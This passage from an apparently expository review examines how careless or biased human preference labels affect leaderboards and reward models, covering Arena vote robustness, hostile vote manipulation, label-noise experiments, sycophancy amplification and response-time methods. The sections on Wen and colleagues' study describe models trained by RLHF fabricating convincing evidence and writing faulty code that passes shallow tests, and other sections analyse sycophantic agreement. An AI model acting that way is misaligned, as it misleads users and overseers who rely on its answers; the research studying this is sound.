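Nobody knows the true difference in value between two chatbot answers, so Xing couldn't estimate the multiplier directly from Arena votes. Xing instead used an experiment with known answers, from *The Attentional Drift Diffusion Model of Simple Perceptual Decision-Making*. In 31,854 trials, 25 people saw two rotated bars and picked the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles and recorded each choice, how long it took and where the person looked.

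People differed widely in how sensitive they were to the angles. Each extra step of difference between the bars raised the log odds of a correct choice by 0.45 for the least sensitive participant and by 2.70 for the most sensitive. With a one-step difference, the least sensitive would be right about 61% of the time and the most sensitive about 94%. By the square rule, a choice between nearly equal bars carries 36 times as much information when the most sensitive participant makes it as when the least sensitive does. The sixfold difference in sensitivity reflects attention, effort and eyesight together, and the data can't separate them.

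Response times carried more information than choices about how much closer one bar was to the target than the other. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer (one bit settles a fifty-fifty question), but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was, compared with 0.035 bits for the response time. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was greatest.

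Gaze behaved like a default, in that people were more likely to choose the bar they looked at longer, even at the same difference in angle. Looking at one bar for a second longer than the other was associated with an increase of 0.91 in the log odds of choosing it, nearly as much as a full step of real difference in angle. As with the reading data, people may have looked longer at the bar they were already inclined to choose.

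Xing argues that response times could help an annotation project distinguish near-ties from large differences that raters missed. The bar experiment doesn't test this, because anyone who looks at both bars has all the evidence, so a slow choice usually means that the bars are similar. With two long answers, a rater who never reaches a false claim near the end of one may choose quickly, while a rater who suspects the claim and checks it may take several minutes. Any method that trains on response times therefore has to account for fast choices that could reflect either an obvious difference or a rater who didn't finish reading.

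### How few votes can change first place

A few votes can also decide a ranking. Huang, Shen and colleagues searched the same 57,477 Arena votes for the ones that most affected which model ranked first. Deleting two of them, or 0.003%, made the top two models swap places. In both votes, the second-place model had lost to one ranked below fortieth. Such upsets are influential because a result that is unlikely under the fitted scores shifts them more than an expected one does.

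*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) reports similar numbers for the same data. Reversing three votes or deleting five changed first place. These are worst cases, found by picking the most influential votes. Picking up to 30 votes at random hardly changed the overall order. Changing a ranking so that the models' confidence intervals no longer overlapped took about 13 times as many votes on average as changing the order alone.

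The top two models were probably so close that almost any change could have switched their order. The result doesn't suggest that Arena confuses strong models with weak ones.

The ranking from MT-bench, a smaller comparison with 80 carefully designed questions and expert raters, was much more robust. Huang, Shen and colleagues had to delete 92 of its 3,355 human votes (2.7%) to change the winner. They suggest that the expert raters and the question design may explain this. But MT-bench compares only six models, and the gap between the best two may be larger, which would make the winner harder to change even if the raters were no more careful.

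Careless voters don't choose their targets, so random votes imitate them better. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) replaced 10% of the Arena votes with random ones and followed three models. One rose from 39th to 34th, another fell from 36th to 41st, and the third stayed at 21st. Five places is a noticeable change among 64 models, but it took thousands of random votes, whereas Huang and her co-authors had to remove only two. Nobody knows whether 10% is realistic, and Zhao and colleagues say the share of careless voters can't be estimated from existing studies.

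Careless votes are also hard to pick out afterwards, because careful people disagree too. Zhao and colleagues gave four committed computer science students unlimited time to judge answers to open-ended questions. Their agreement beyond chance was at most 0.27 on any aspect, and sometimes below zero. The researchers suggest comparing each voter's overall ranking of the models instead, because they assume that people who disagree about single answers still tend to agree about which models are better. This looks risky because, in Garbacea's Bradley-Terry estimates, 57% of the 115 voters had rankings with a near-zero or negative correlation with the pooled ranking. A filter of this kind would flag many of them whether or not they had read the answers.

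### Hostile votes and the platform's defences

An attacker who wants to promote a particular model must first recognise its anonymous answers. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) reports that a simple program can identify a model from the words in its response with over 95% accuracy. In a simulated copy of the leaderboard, lifting the second-placed model to first took 696 hostile votes. The attacker needed about 45,000 conversations to cast them, because most did not include the target.

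The researchers worked with Arena's developers, who said that they knew of no real attempt to manipulate the ranking. The site already limited how often people could vote, looked for malicious users and used a commercial service to block bots. It was adding logins and a further bot test. Even so, in October 2024, Zhao and colleagues sent 100 automated queries to the live site and managed to submit votes, which they cast as ties to avoid distorting the data.

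The platform has since published more about how it ranks models. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a policy updated in April 2026, a model needs at least 1,000 votes before it appears on the leaderboard, and anyone can inspect the ranking code. Arena now shows the range of ranks each model could plausibly hold, a fair response to near-ties. In September 2025, LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* announced filters for misplaced requests, such as requests for pictures sent to text models.

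These measures deal with bots, sampling error and misplaced prompts. The policy doesn't mention attention checks or any other test of whether voters read the answers. RSI Arena, described earlier, used attention checks, and its voters passed nearly all of them but still favoured the longer answer.

Arena also reweights the votes so that its scores don't depend on how often it shows each pair. That removes one source of arbitrariness, but it doesn't make the log odds satisfy the cycle condition. In the example with three responses, B comes first because the pairs have equal weights.

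Some evidence suggests that Arena voters have not become less attentive over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* examines 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that never changed. The share of votes for "both are bad" averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It also rose among returning voters. In 2024, when most people voted, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes in each pair stayed flat. That share should have fallen if voters had been reading less carefully.

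Voters may have raised their standards or noticed more flaws. Higher standards seem likelier, because more careful reading would probably also have made the stronger model easier to recognise. But a flat share doesn't show how attentive voters were. If they missed most hidden errors in 2023 and just as many in 2024, the share would not have moved.

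## What careless labels do to a reward model

Careless labels can weaken what a reward model learns or reverse it, depending on where the mistakes fall. Suppose 80% of attentive raters prefer response A to response B, and 20% of all labels then flip by accident. Out of 100 labels, 64 of the 80 for A survive, and 4 of the 20 for B turn into votes for A, so A ends up with 68%. If $p$ is the share of attentive raters who prefer A and $f$ is the share of labels that flip, A's new share $p'$ satisfies

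$$p' - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2f)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Random flips therefore shrink A's lead but can't reverse it unless more than half of all labels flip. In this example, a 20% flip rate lowers the log odds, which the reward model learns as its margin, from 1.39 to 0.75. For 20% of labels to flip, 40% would have to be random clicks, because a random click still picks the intended side half the time.

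Suppose 60% of attentive raters prefer a short, correct answer to a long one, but 30% of all labels go to the longer answer regardless of content. The short answer then gets 60% of the remaining 70%, or 42% of all labels. Its log-odds margin falls from +0.41 to −0.32, so the reward model ranks the worse answer first.

More labels make up for random flips. A majority of seven raters picks answer A at least 95% of the time when 80% of labels favour it, and a majority of 19 does so when 68% of labels favour it. When raters habitually choose the longer answer, extra raters only make the wrong result more certain, and a majority of 101 would pick the long answer about 95% of the time. This happens even if the raters don't influence each other because, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out, independent errors average out only if they are centred on the true preference.

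The closer a pair is, the fewer biased labels it takes to reverse the ranking.

| Attentive raters who prefer the short answer | Share of labels that must go to the longer answer to produce a tie |
|---|---|
| 55% | 9% |
| 60% | 17% |
| 80% | 38% |
| 95% | 47% |

Some raters pick the longer answer automatically, which exaggerates its lead when it is the better one. If 30% of labels are given this way, a 60% preference for the longer answer becomes 72%. Long answers also gain when they are worse, so the reward model learns to treat length as a sign of quality.

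### Training on swapped labels

Wu, who ran the experiment on secretly swapped choices described earlier, also tested how random label flips affect training. Wu swapped the chosen and rejected responses in 0, 10, 20, 30 or 50% of the 160,800 training pairs in Anthropic's public dataset and trained reward models on each version. At 50%, the labels contain no information about preference. Wu used two models, DeBERTa-v3-base, which has 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), and Gemma-2-2B, which has 2 billion. At each level, Wu trained the smaller model five times and the larger one three times, from different random starting points, and tested them on 8,552 pairs with unswapped labels.

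According to curves fitted to the results, swapping 16.3% of labels halved the smaller model's average reward margin, and swapping 32.6% halved the larger model's. Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the chosen response scored higher, hardly changed at first. The table gives results for the smaller model.

| Labels swapped | Fall in accuracy | Test pairs ranked differently from the clean model |
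|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11.3% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20.4% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 43.7% |

Wu concludes that a laboratory that monitors only accuracy would not notice that a tenth of its labels were wrong. That is fair, but the arithmetic above predicts most of this result. Accuracy depends on which response scores higher, and random flips usually don't change the order. A reward model that fitted the swapped labels exactly would lose half its margin when about 15% of labels were swapped for pairs on which raters divide 95 to 5, and about 25% for near ties. The smaller model lost half its margin within this range. The larger one kept more of its margin than an exact fit would, perhaps because a single pass through the data doesn't produce an exact fit.

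Halving every margin does little harm if the laboratory adjusts the penalty for drifting from the original model. The pairs that changed order are more concerning, although some would probably have changed anyway. Two models trained on the same clean labels from different starting points also disagree on some pairs. The smaller model's rankings became less confident as the labels got worse. Its confident correct rankings fell from 39% of test pairs to almost none at 50%, while confident mistakes did not become more common.

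Statistical tests that compared several corrupted reward models with several clean ones detected even 10% corruption, but a laboratory seldom has labels that it knows are clean. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, that went unnoticed for months after the dataset's release, until people found it by manual inspection. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred response in nearly half of all examples.

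### Scores that follow length

With no labels swapped, the rewards in Wu's experiment had a correlation of 0.16 with response length, as expected given that raters tend to like longer answers. The correlation rose to 0.22 with 10% of labels swapped and 0.29 with 30%. At 50% it fell to 0.15, but the rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the scores, reached 0.39. Wu's main text describes a rise from 0.16 to 0.39, which compares two measures and makes the trend look steadier than it was.

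The 0.39 is still striking because swapping half the labels at random makes longer responses win about as often as they lose, so the labels can't have taught the model to favour length. The order may come from how the network processes longer texts. The scores are very close together then, so their order matters mainly when someone uses it to pick a winner.

A language model can learn to exploit a reward that favours length. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment by Singhal and others in which a model trained against a reward model built from Stack Exchange votes wrote long answers of lower quality.

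### Close pairs and clear pairs

Wu also swapped 30% of labels selectively, choosing either the pairs with the smallest reward margins or those with the largest. Swapping labels on the smallest-margin pairs nearly destroyed what both reward models learned, while swapping them on the largest-margin pairs left it largely intact. The smaller model ranked 40% of test pairs differently from the clean model after the smallest-margin swaps, compared with 23% after the largest-margin swaps. Wu argues that human mistakes are therefore more dangerous than random noise, because people are most likely to err on close calls.

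A simple count predicts the opposite, that swapping labels does more harm on clear pairs than on close ones. Suppose that out of 100 pairs, raters correctly label 95% of the 30 clearest and 55% of the 30 closest. Swapping all the labels on the clear pairs reduces the number of correct labels from 28.5 to 1.5, while swapping all those on the close pairs reduces it only from 16.5 to 13.5. Wrong labels on clear pairs also shift the reward model's scores more during training.

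Wu believes that close pairs teach a reward model more than this count allows for, and that may be right. But Wu doesn't say which model's margins were used to sort pairs into close and clear, which makes the result hard to interpret. It needs repeating before a laboratory relies on it to decide which labels to check.

### Picking the best of 64

Wu tested whether corrupted rewards lead to worse answers using best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N responses to a prompt and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. The language model wrote 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. Each reward model picked from the first response, the first two, and so on up to all 64, and the clean reward model then scored the responses picked.

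With clean labels, selection raised the winners' score by 0.335. The gain shrank as more labels were swapped and was practically zero at 50%, where picking the best of 64 responses was no better than picking one at random. Yet the reward models trained on swapped labels still gave their own winners higher scores as the number of candidate responses grew.

Both results at 50% follow from the design. A reward model can't learn which responses people prefer from labels that contain no preferences, and the highest of 64 random numbers is usually larger than the highest of two. The rising score is still a useful warning, because a laboratory that checks only its own reward model's scores will see an apparent improvement whether or not the answers get better.

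The clean reward model is also a weak standard. It shares training data with the models it is used to evaluate, including any bias towards length in that data, and the 0.335 is apparently the score it gives its own choices. If a corrupted model corrected one of the clean model's biases, the test would count that as damage. Independent human judgements of the winners would be a better measure.

### What random swaps leave out

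Wu estimates that 10 to 15% of the labels were already wrong before any were swapped, based on the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and the original raters. If so, the smaller model's margin halved when about a quarter of its labels were wrong in total. But if every disagreement came from a mistake, and the researchers and raters made mistakes equally often, each group would have been wrong about a quarter of the time. Wu's estimate therefore makes sense only if much of the disagreement was a difference of opinion.

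Commercial reward models typically have 7 to 70 billion parameters or more. If the difference between the two tested models continues at larger sizes, these would tolerate more noise. Wu cites an earlier study in which reward models seemed robust when fewer than 30 to 40% of labels were randomly flipped, but warns that larger models may also learn subtler surface cues that hide the damage.

The main limitation is that Wu swaps labels at random, regardless of the responses' content. Raters who skip the ends of long answers, or trust a confident tone, make mistakes that depend on the text. Wu's uniform swaps correspond to the preference that falls from 80% to 68%, and don't test the case in which the short answer wrongly ranks lower. Wu could test that by giving 30% of the labels to the longer response regardless of quality, then measuring how often the reward model prefers a long, wrong answer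 to a short, right one.

### When training amplifies a bias

Training a language model on a biased reward can make the bias much stronger. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this for responses that agree with a user's false belief. They start from the distribution a language model would reach if training maximised the reward perfectly, subject to the penalty for drifting from the original model. With a penalty strength of $\beta$, each response becomes more or less likely in proportion to $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is its reward. The odds of agreeing with the user then change as follows:

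$$\text{odds after training} = \text{odds before training} \times \frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

Here $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the original model's agreeing responses, and $m_0$ is the average over its correcting responses. Agreement becomes more common exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$.

Suppose raters choose an agreeing response over a correcting one 60% of the time, and the reward model learns this as a margin of 0.41 for every such pair. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the odds of agreeing grow 58-fold. A model that agreed with 20% of false beliefs before training would agree with 94% afterwards. If 20% of the labels were flipped at random, the raters' measured preference for agreeing would fall to 56%, and the trained model would still agree 74% of the time. A model that almost always corrected users before training would change less, with an agreement rate of 0.1% rising to about 5%.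 Real training stops short of the optimum, so these figures show the direction and potential size of the effect.

Under light optimisation, only the average rewards matter, so agreement rises if agreeing responses score higher on average. Strong optimisation gives more weight to rare, very high scores, which can make agreement fall instead. Suppose every agreeing response scores 1, while one correction in 20 scores 3 and the rest score 0. With $\beta$ at 2, $m_1$ is 1.65 and $m_0$ is 1.17, so agreement increases. With $\beta$ at one third, $m_1$ is 20 and $m_0$ is about 406, so agreement almost disappears. A laboratory that compares only average rewards could therefore predict the wrong direction of change.

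### From raters' choices to a reward gap

The reward model learns the gap in reward between agreeing and correcting responses from pairs that contain one of each. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters' choices exactly, the average gap equals the average log odds of raters choosing the agreeing response.

This average can be negative even when raters choose agreement most of the time. Suppose nine in ten agreeing responses beat a correction 60% of the time, but the tenth is so bad that it wins only 1% of the time. Raters then choose the agreeing response 54% of the time overall, but the average log odds are slightly negative (−0.09). Light optimisation would therefore make the language model agree less often.

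When attention varies between pairs, there may be no set of scores that fits the raters' choices, and the fitted rewards can then favour a different kind of response than the raters do on average. Shapira and colleagues construct an example with four responses in which raters' log odds favour agreement by 0.32 on average, but the fitted rewards favour correction by 0.07. They also prove that the rewards favour the same side as the raters if the average bias exceeds a bound based on the reward model's error on these pairs.

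Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters might favour agreement because a response that supports the user may seem kinder, or because the rater may share the user's mistake. Shared mistakes should be more common when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, as on Chatbot Arena. They therefore conjecture that votes from people judging answers to their own prompts produce more sycophantic models than labels from independent raters, but they did not test this.

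### Testing the reward gap

Shapira and colleagues looked for reward gaps in three public reward models with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, all trained on human comparisons. The prompts came from an existing test of sycophancy. In one, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat and adds that the answer is probably yes. In others, the user challenges the assistant's previous answer with "Are you sure?" For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses after being told to support the user and 64 after being told to be accurate.

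All three reward models gave corrective responses the higher average reward on most prompts, but agreeing responses scored higher on roughly 30 to 40% of them. In best-of-N selection with a different language model, choosing from more responses produced more agreement on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and less on the others, as predicted. That language model also agreed with users more often after reinforcement learning than before it.

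The best-of-N result is partly a product of the method, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and chose the winning responses. Still, it shows that the gap carries over to another language model's responses. The comparison before and after reinforcement learning is closer to real practice, but it involves only one pair of models.

The two sets of responses were produced under different instructions, so they may also have differed in tone and length. Shapira and colleagues did not control for either, and acknowledge that the reward models may have rewarded an encouraging style rather than agreement itself. They also had no labels linking the gap to particular raters. Their experiment therefore gives stronger evidence for the link between reward and behaviour than for the link between raters and reward.

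The theory also suggests a remedy, which is to subtract just enough reward from agreeing responses to keep agreement at its original level. In the example with a 60% preference, the deduction would be 0.41 points. The method requires a program that reliably recognises agreement with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues have not tested their minimal version in training.

### More convincing without being more correct

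In 2024, Wen and colleagues studied whether a language model trained on imperfect judgements learns to mislead people. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and a coding model of the same size to write programs. For the questions, they used two reward models, one based on untimed human evaluations of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For the programs, they rewarded code that passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people usually check programs with a few simple tests.

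They then had 35 readers and 10 student programmers judge outputs from before and after training, without saying which was which. The readers had three minutes for each answer and the programmers had ten minutes for each program. These limits applied only to this evaluation and did not affect the labels used for training.

Approval went up in all three settings, while correctness barely changed. People also accepted more of the wrong outputs.

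| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, human evaluations | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators had not become careless. During a trial round, Wen and colleagues had removed anyone who blindly agreed with the model, cheated or made very careless checks. Readers used the full three minutes before and after the model's training, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The trained model made up more believable evidence for wrong answers. Its faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote.

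In a control run, the researchers rewarded only correct answers and programs that passed every test. Correctness improved, and people accepted far fewer additional errors. This suggests that the imperfect rewards caused the problem, since the same training method produced less of it with accurate rewards.

### The missing stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reran part of the experiment and found serious flaws in it. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026) reports that the training code cut each story off so early that about 86 to 88% of the questions couldn't be answered from the remaining text, as judged by GPT-4o. The reward model was given the question, the two possible answers and the argument, but not the story. The language model usually had too little text to determine the right answer, and the reward model couldn't check it, so a persuasive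 argument was the main thing left to reward.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with Chatbot Arena votes. They gave the full story to both models, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, compared with around 50% throughout the original experiment. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose, so the original pattern depended on more than the missing text.

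The original researchers replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because people with little time can't check a long article either. The story experiment therefore models extreme inattention, in which nobody opens the source. It doesn't show what happens when raters read most of a text and miss some errors. The researchers' paper presented the setup as ordinary RLHF and did not mention that the information was limited.

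Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluations or the training with the other question-answering reward. They accept that optimising for human approval can teach a model to mislead, and say this has happened in deployed products trained on users' feedback. They object that the experiment reveals little about how often it happens with paid raters.

This criticism applies less to the programming result, because the reward was meant to imitate a superficial check and the evaluators made similar checks. But about a third of the problem descriptions were also cut short, and the 384-token limit on each program may have made the code dense and hard to read. Repeating the human evaluation with complete problems and longer programs would show how much of the effect comes from the easy tests.

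## Corrections that use attentiveness estimates and response times

A laboratory that already has careless labels can try to remove them or give them less weight before it trains a reward model. This is hardest when the labels come from ordinary users. For example, ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers to her question and asks which is better. She knows what she wanted to find out, but she isn't paid to read both answers, and OpenAI can't plant test items among her questions or make her judge a pair again.

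*Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) proposes a way to estimate a user's attentiveness from her choices. A company shows her two answers, one from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. Attentive users should pick the stronger model's answer more often, while users who click at random should pick each model's answer half the time.

### Inferring attentiveness from choices

For a question $x$, let $p(x)$ be the share of all people who would prefer A's answer. Cai and Li assume that a user with attentiveness $\eta$ picks A's answer with probability

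$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \eta\left(p(x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

A user whose attentiveness $\eta$ is 1 chooses as an attentive member of the population would, and one whose $\eta$ is 0 picks either option with equal probability. Over all her questions, a user picks A with probability $\tfrac{1}{2} + \eta(\mu - \tfrac{1}{2})$, where $\mu$ is A's average win rate among fully attentive users. If $\mu$ is 0.74 and she picks A 62% of the time, her attentiveness is 0.12 / 0.24, or 0.5.

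One user's choices give only a rough estimate of her attentiveness, so Cai and Li pool evidence across users with an expectation-maximisation algorithm. It starts from a guess about how attentiveness varies among users and calculates the probability of each level for each user, given her choices. It then updates the guess to match these probabilities and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilise.

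Suppose 80% of users are attentive, with an attentiveness of 0.98, the rest are casual, with an attentiveness of 0.2, and $\mu$ is 0.74. A user who picks A in 30 of 50 pairs has a 38% chance of being attentive, and one who picks A in 35 has a 97% chance. Cai and Li suggest keeping a user's labels only if the company is, say, 95% sure that her attentiveness exceeds a chosen level. In this example, she must pick A at least 35 times. The rule would keep about 2% of the casual users but discard 23% of the attentive ones.

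### The gain from filtering

Cai and Li tested the method on simulated users, typically 400 of them with up to 50 pairs each. With probability $\eta$, each simulated user chose the answer that a large reward model scored higher, and otherwise chose at random. They then trained language models with direct preference optimisation, once on all the labels and once on the labels of the 80% of users with the highest estimated attentiveness. The table shows how often each trained model's answers beat those of the same model before training.

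| Model and source of prompts | Users of two types: all labels → filtered | Users on a continuous range: all labels → filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, UltraFeedback | 63% → 67% | 58% → 64% |
| Qwen 7B, HelpSteer3 | 67% → 73% | 67% → 68% |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 52% → 56% | 51% → 52% |
| Llama 8B, HelpSteer3 | 58% → 66% | 56% → 60% |

Filtering helped in all eight comparisons, by about four points on average. But the reward model that simulated the users apparently also judged the results, so the gain shows that filtering recovered that model's preferences. The cut-off also suited the simulation with two types of user, in which exactly 80% were attentive. Cai and Li found that stricter filtering worked better when more users were casual.

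The method needs a gap in quality between the two models. When both answers came from the same model, the win rate was 59% with or without the filter. A filter that used the simulated users' true attentiveness reached 67%. A wide gap makes careless users easier to find, but Cai and Li warn that very weak answers can make the training pairs less useful. Real users would also sometimes have to read poor answers.

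### Careful users with unusual tastes

Cai and Li separate attentiveness from preference by assuming that $\mu$ is known and the same for every user. Without that assumption, a user who picks A 60% of the time could be fully attentive, with $\mu$ at 0.6, or mostly clicking at random, with $\mu$ at 1 and $\eta$ at 0.2. The choices would look the same in both cases, which is the problem Xing identified with using labels alone. Cai and Li suggest estimating $\mu$ by having engineers or language experts label a few dozen pairs.

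An error in that estimate matters less than the assumption that everyone shares the same value. If all users have judged equally many pairs, the method ranks them by how often they chose the stronger model. A careful user who prefers the weaker model's style, perhaps for its brevity, ranks below someone who clicks at random.

Suppose 700 of 1,000 users are attentive and pick A 74% of the time, 200 click at random, and 100 are equally attentive but pick A only 40% of the time. Each judges 50 pairs. Dropping everyone who picked A at most 25 times removes about a fifth of the users, including 94 of the 100 attentive users who usually pick B but only 111 of the 200 random clickers.

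Cai and Li's simulations couldn't reveal this problem, because every attentive user in them followed the same reward model. A similar loss is plausible with real raters, because filtering by consistency changed about one in nine harm verdicts in PluriHarms.

Cai and Li suggest grouping users, for example by field of study, and giving each group its own $\mu$. In a simulation with 5,000 users in two known groups, the algorithm moved towards the correct value for each. This protects dissenters only if the groups match their tastes. Another suggestion is to let a reward model estimate $\mu$ from each user's own questions. That would help a user whose questions suit model B, but not one who disagrees with the reward model.

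A company could also check whether a suspected user's choices are predictable from the text. This would distinguish a user who consistently prefers brief answers from one who clicks at random. But it would also clear a user who always picks the longer answer without reading.

The method addresses uneven attention between users but assumes that each user is equally attentive to everything they label. Cai and Li acknowledge that users may read long answers less carefully and propose that future work estimate attentiveness for each label.

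### Evidence that builds up over time

Response times can make each choice more informative. Psychologists often describe quick decisions with the drift-diffusion model, in which evidence for the two options accumulates, with random fluctuations, until it reaches the boundary for one of them. When one option is much better, the evidence drifts quickly towards its boundary, so the decision takes less time than when the options are nearly equal.

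Let $v$ be the difference in value between A and B, and $b$ the distance to each boundary. The basic version of the model gives

$$P(\text{choose A}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2bv}} \qquad \text{average time} = \frac{b\tanh(bv)}{v}$$

where $\tanh$ is an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1. At $v = 0$ the average time is $b^2$. The choice formula is the Bradley-Terry model with a different scale. The table sets $b$ to 1.

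| Difference in value | Choose A | Average time | Standard deviation of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 | 0.12 |

When the difference increases from 2 to 4, the choices barely change but the average response time almost halves. Response times can therefore show how strong a preference is when nearly everyone makes the same choice. A single response time is weak evidence about a close pair, because the spread of individual times is much larger than the difference between the averages.

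Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use the fact that, with $b$ at 1, the average choice divided by the average time equals $v$. Choices count as +1 for A and −1 for B, so the second row gives 0.76 / 0.76 = 1. Dividing by a badly estimated time would distort the reward, so they train on

$$\left(Y - (T - t)\,\tilde{r} - r\,t\right)^2$$

Here $Y$ is the choice, $T$ the measured time, $t$ the predicted average time for the pair, and $r$ the reward difference being learned. The preliminary estimate $\tilde{r}$ can come from choices alone. The middle term makes the loss robust by canceling the main effect of small errors in $t$ and $\tilde{r}$.

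Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, rely only on the order of the times. They sort comparisons by speed within groups, such as all the comparisons by one rater, so that slow and fast readers don't get mixed up. The reward model then learns to give faster choices larger margins. For one fast choice with margin $s_1$ and one slow choice with margin $s_2$, training maximises

$$\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2} + 1} \times \frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_2} + 1}$$

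If both margins are 1, the product is 0.31. If the fast choice has a margin of 1.5 and the slow one 0.5, the product rises to 0.39. Under an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, the equal margins would have a slightly higher likelihood.

### Response times and differing preferences

Two papers from May 2026 use response times to account for differences in people's preferences. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) tries to recover the average strength of preference in a group of anonymous raters. Suppose 70% of raters mildly prefer A ($v = 0.5$) and 30% strongly prefer B ($v = -2$). A wins 52% of the choices, even though the average $v$ is −0.25, which favours B. The raters who prefer B decide in about half the time, and the method uses this difference to count their preference at its full strength.

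The method protects a minority with strong views, provided that all raters have the same boundary. An impatient rater with a low boundary also answers quickly, so the method would overestimate the strength of her preferences.

Careless clicks can also distort the boundary estimate, because the method relies heavily on the fastest answers. In a hypothetical set of 5,000 answers about evenly matched options, the formula should return about the true boundary of 1.25. If 1% of the answers were careless clicks made in about 3% of the average time, it would return about 0.54. Removing implausibly fast answers first would help, but this requires choosing a cutoff.

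Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, use a neural network to predict a new person's next choice from a few of her earlier choices and response times, without training it further. They prove that a simplified network of this kind can't always do so from choices alone. This limitation comes from the network's design, since an ordinary Bradley-Terry model fitted to enough varied choices by one person could recover her preferences.

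The table compares the evidence for these methods. In each case the baseline learned from choices alone.

| Study | What people compared | Choices and times | Result with response times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sawarni and colleagues | Abstract items and AI-generated images | Simulated | Lower error in the learned rewards |
| Kaufmann and colleagues | Abstract items | Simulated | Matched the baseline with 61–83% of the data |
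| Kaufmann and colleagues | Language-model answers | Real | Performed poorly |
| Echenique and colleagues | Money now or more money later | Real, 98 people | Estimated preferences closer to the group's average |
| Sun and colleagues | Pairs of foods | Real, 42 people | 70.5% accuracy on new people, against 63.1% |

Sawarni and colleagues used images from a real dataset, but a scoring program generated the choices and a drift-diffusion simulation generated the response times. Echenique and colleagues measured error as the angle between the estimated preferences and an average over the participants. With 5,000 choices, the error was about 3.6 degrees with response times and about 6.5 degrees without them. In Sun's food data, the gain from response times was smaller when the network saw only four earlier choices, with accuracy rising from 58.1% to 60.5%.

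Only one of these tests used real response times from people judging language-model answers, and it found no benefit. Kaufmann and colleagues used MultiPref, which has four raters per pair, and grouped the times by rater and by text length. They suspect the times were uninformative because raters also had to grade several qualities and justify their choices. A simpler task might give better results, but nobody has shown this for long answers.

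### A quick choice and a slow one

Eight seconds may be enough for a rater to choose between two 300-word answers if one opens with a refusal and the other starts to answer the question. If both open well, she can't have read them in that time, and she probably chose based on length or formatting. A method that infers strong preferences from fast choices would do so in both cases.

Grouping by rater doesn't separate careless choices from strong preferences. If a rater skims some pairs and studies others, the skimmed pairs will be her fastest, so *ResponseRank* would give them the largest margins. Grouping by length as well reduces the effect of text length, but the fastest choices within each group may still be the least careful.

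Quick clicks are especially harmful when they favour the same kind of answer. Suppose careful raters slightly prefer the shorter answer, with $v$ at −0.2 and $b$ at 1, but 30% of all choices are quick clicks on the longer one, each taking 0.1 time units. Choices alone give an estimate of +0.16, which wrongly favours the longer answer. Dividing the average choice by the average time raises the estimate to +0.22, because the quick clicks shorten the average time. Quick clicks split at random between the two answers would cancel out on average and mainly add noise.

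Now suppose the rater takes four minutes. At 200 words a minute, reading both answers takes three minutes, which leaves one for deciding. She may have found the choice close, looked up a claim or answered the phone. In PreferRead, slower reading was associated with disagreement, which suggests that difficulty explains some slow choices but doesn't show which ones.

Treating reading time as decision time makes strong preferences look weak. When $v$ is 1, the decision takes 0.76 time units on average. If the recorded time includes two more units of reading, the estimate of $v$ falls from 1 to 0.28. Sawarni and colleagues assume that the time needed to take in the options is known, and show that small errors in this time have little effect. They note that it may depend on the text in language tasks, where the error could easily exceed the decision time.

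Records of scrolling or reading would therefore be more useful than total time. They could show that a quick rater never reached the second half of an answer, or that a slow one spent most of her time on one disputed passage.

### Giving less weight to biased comparisons

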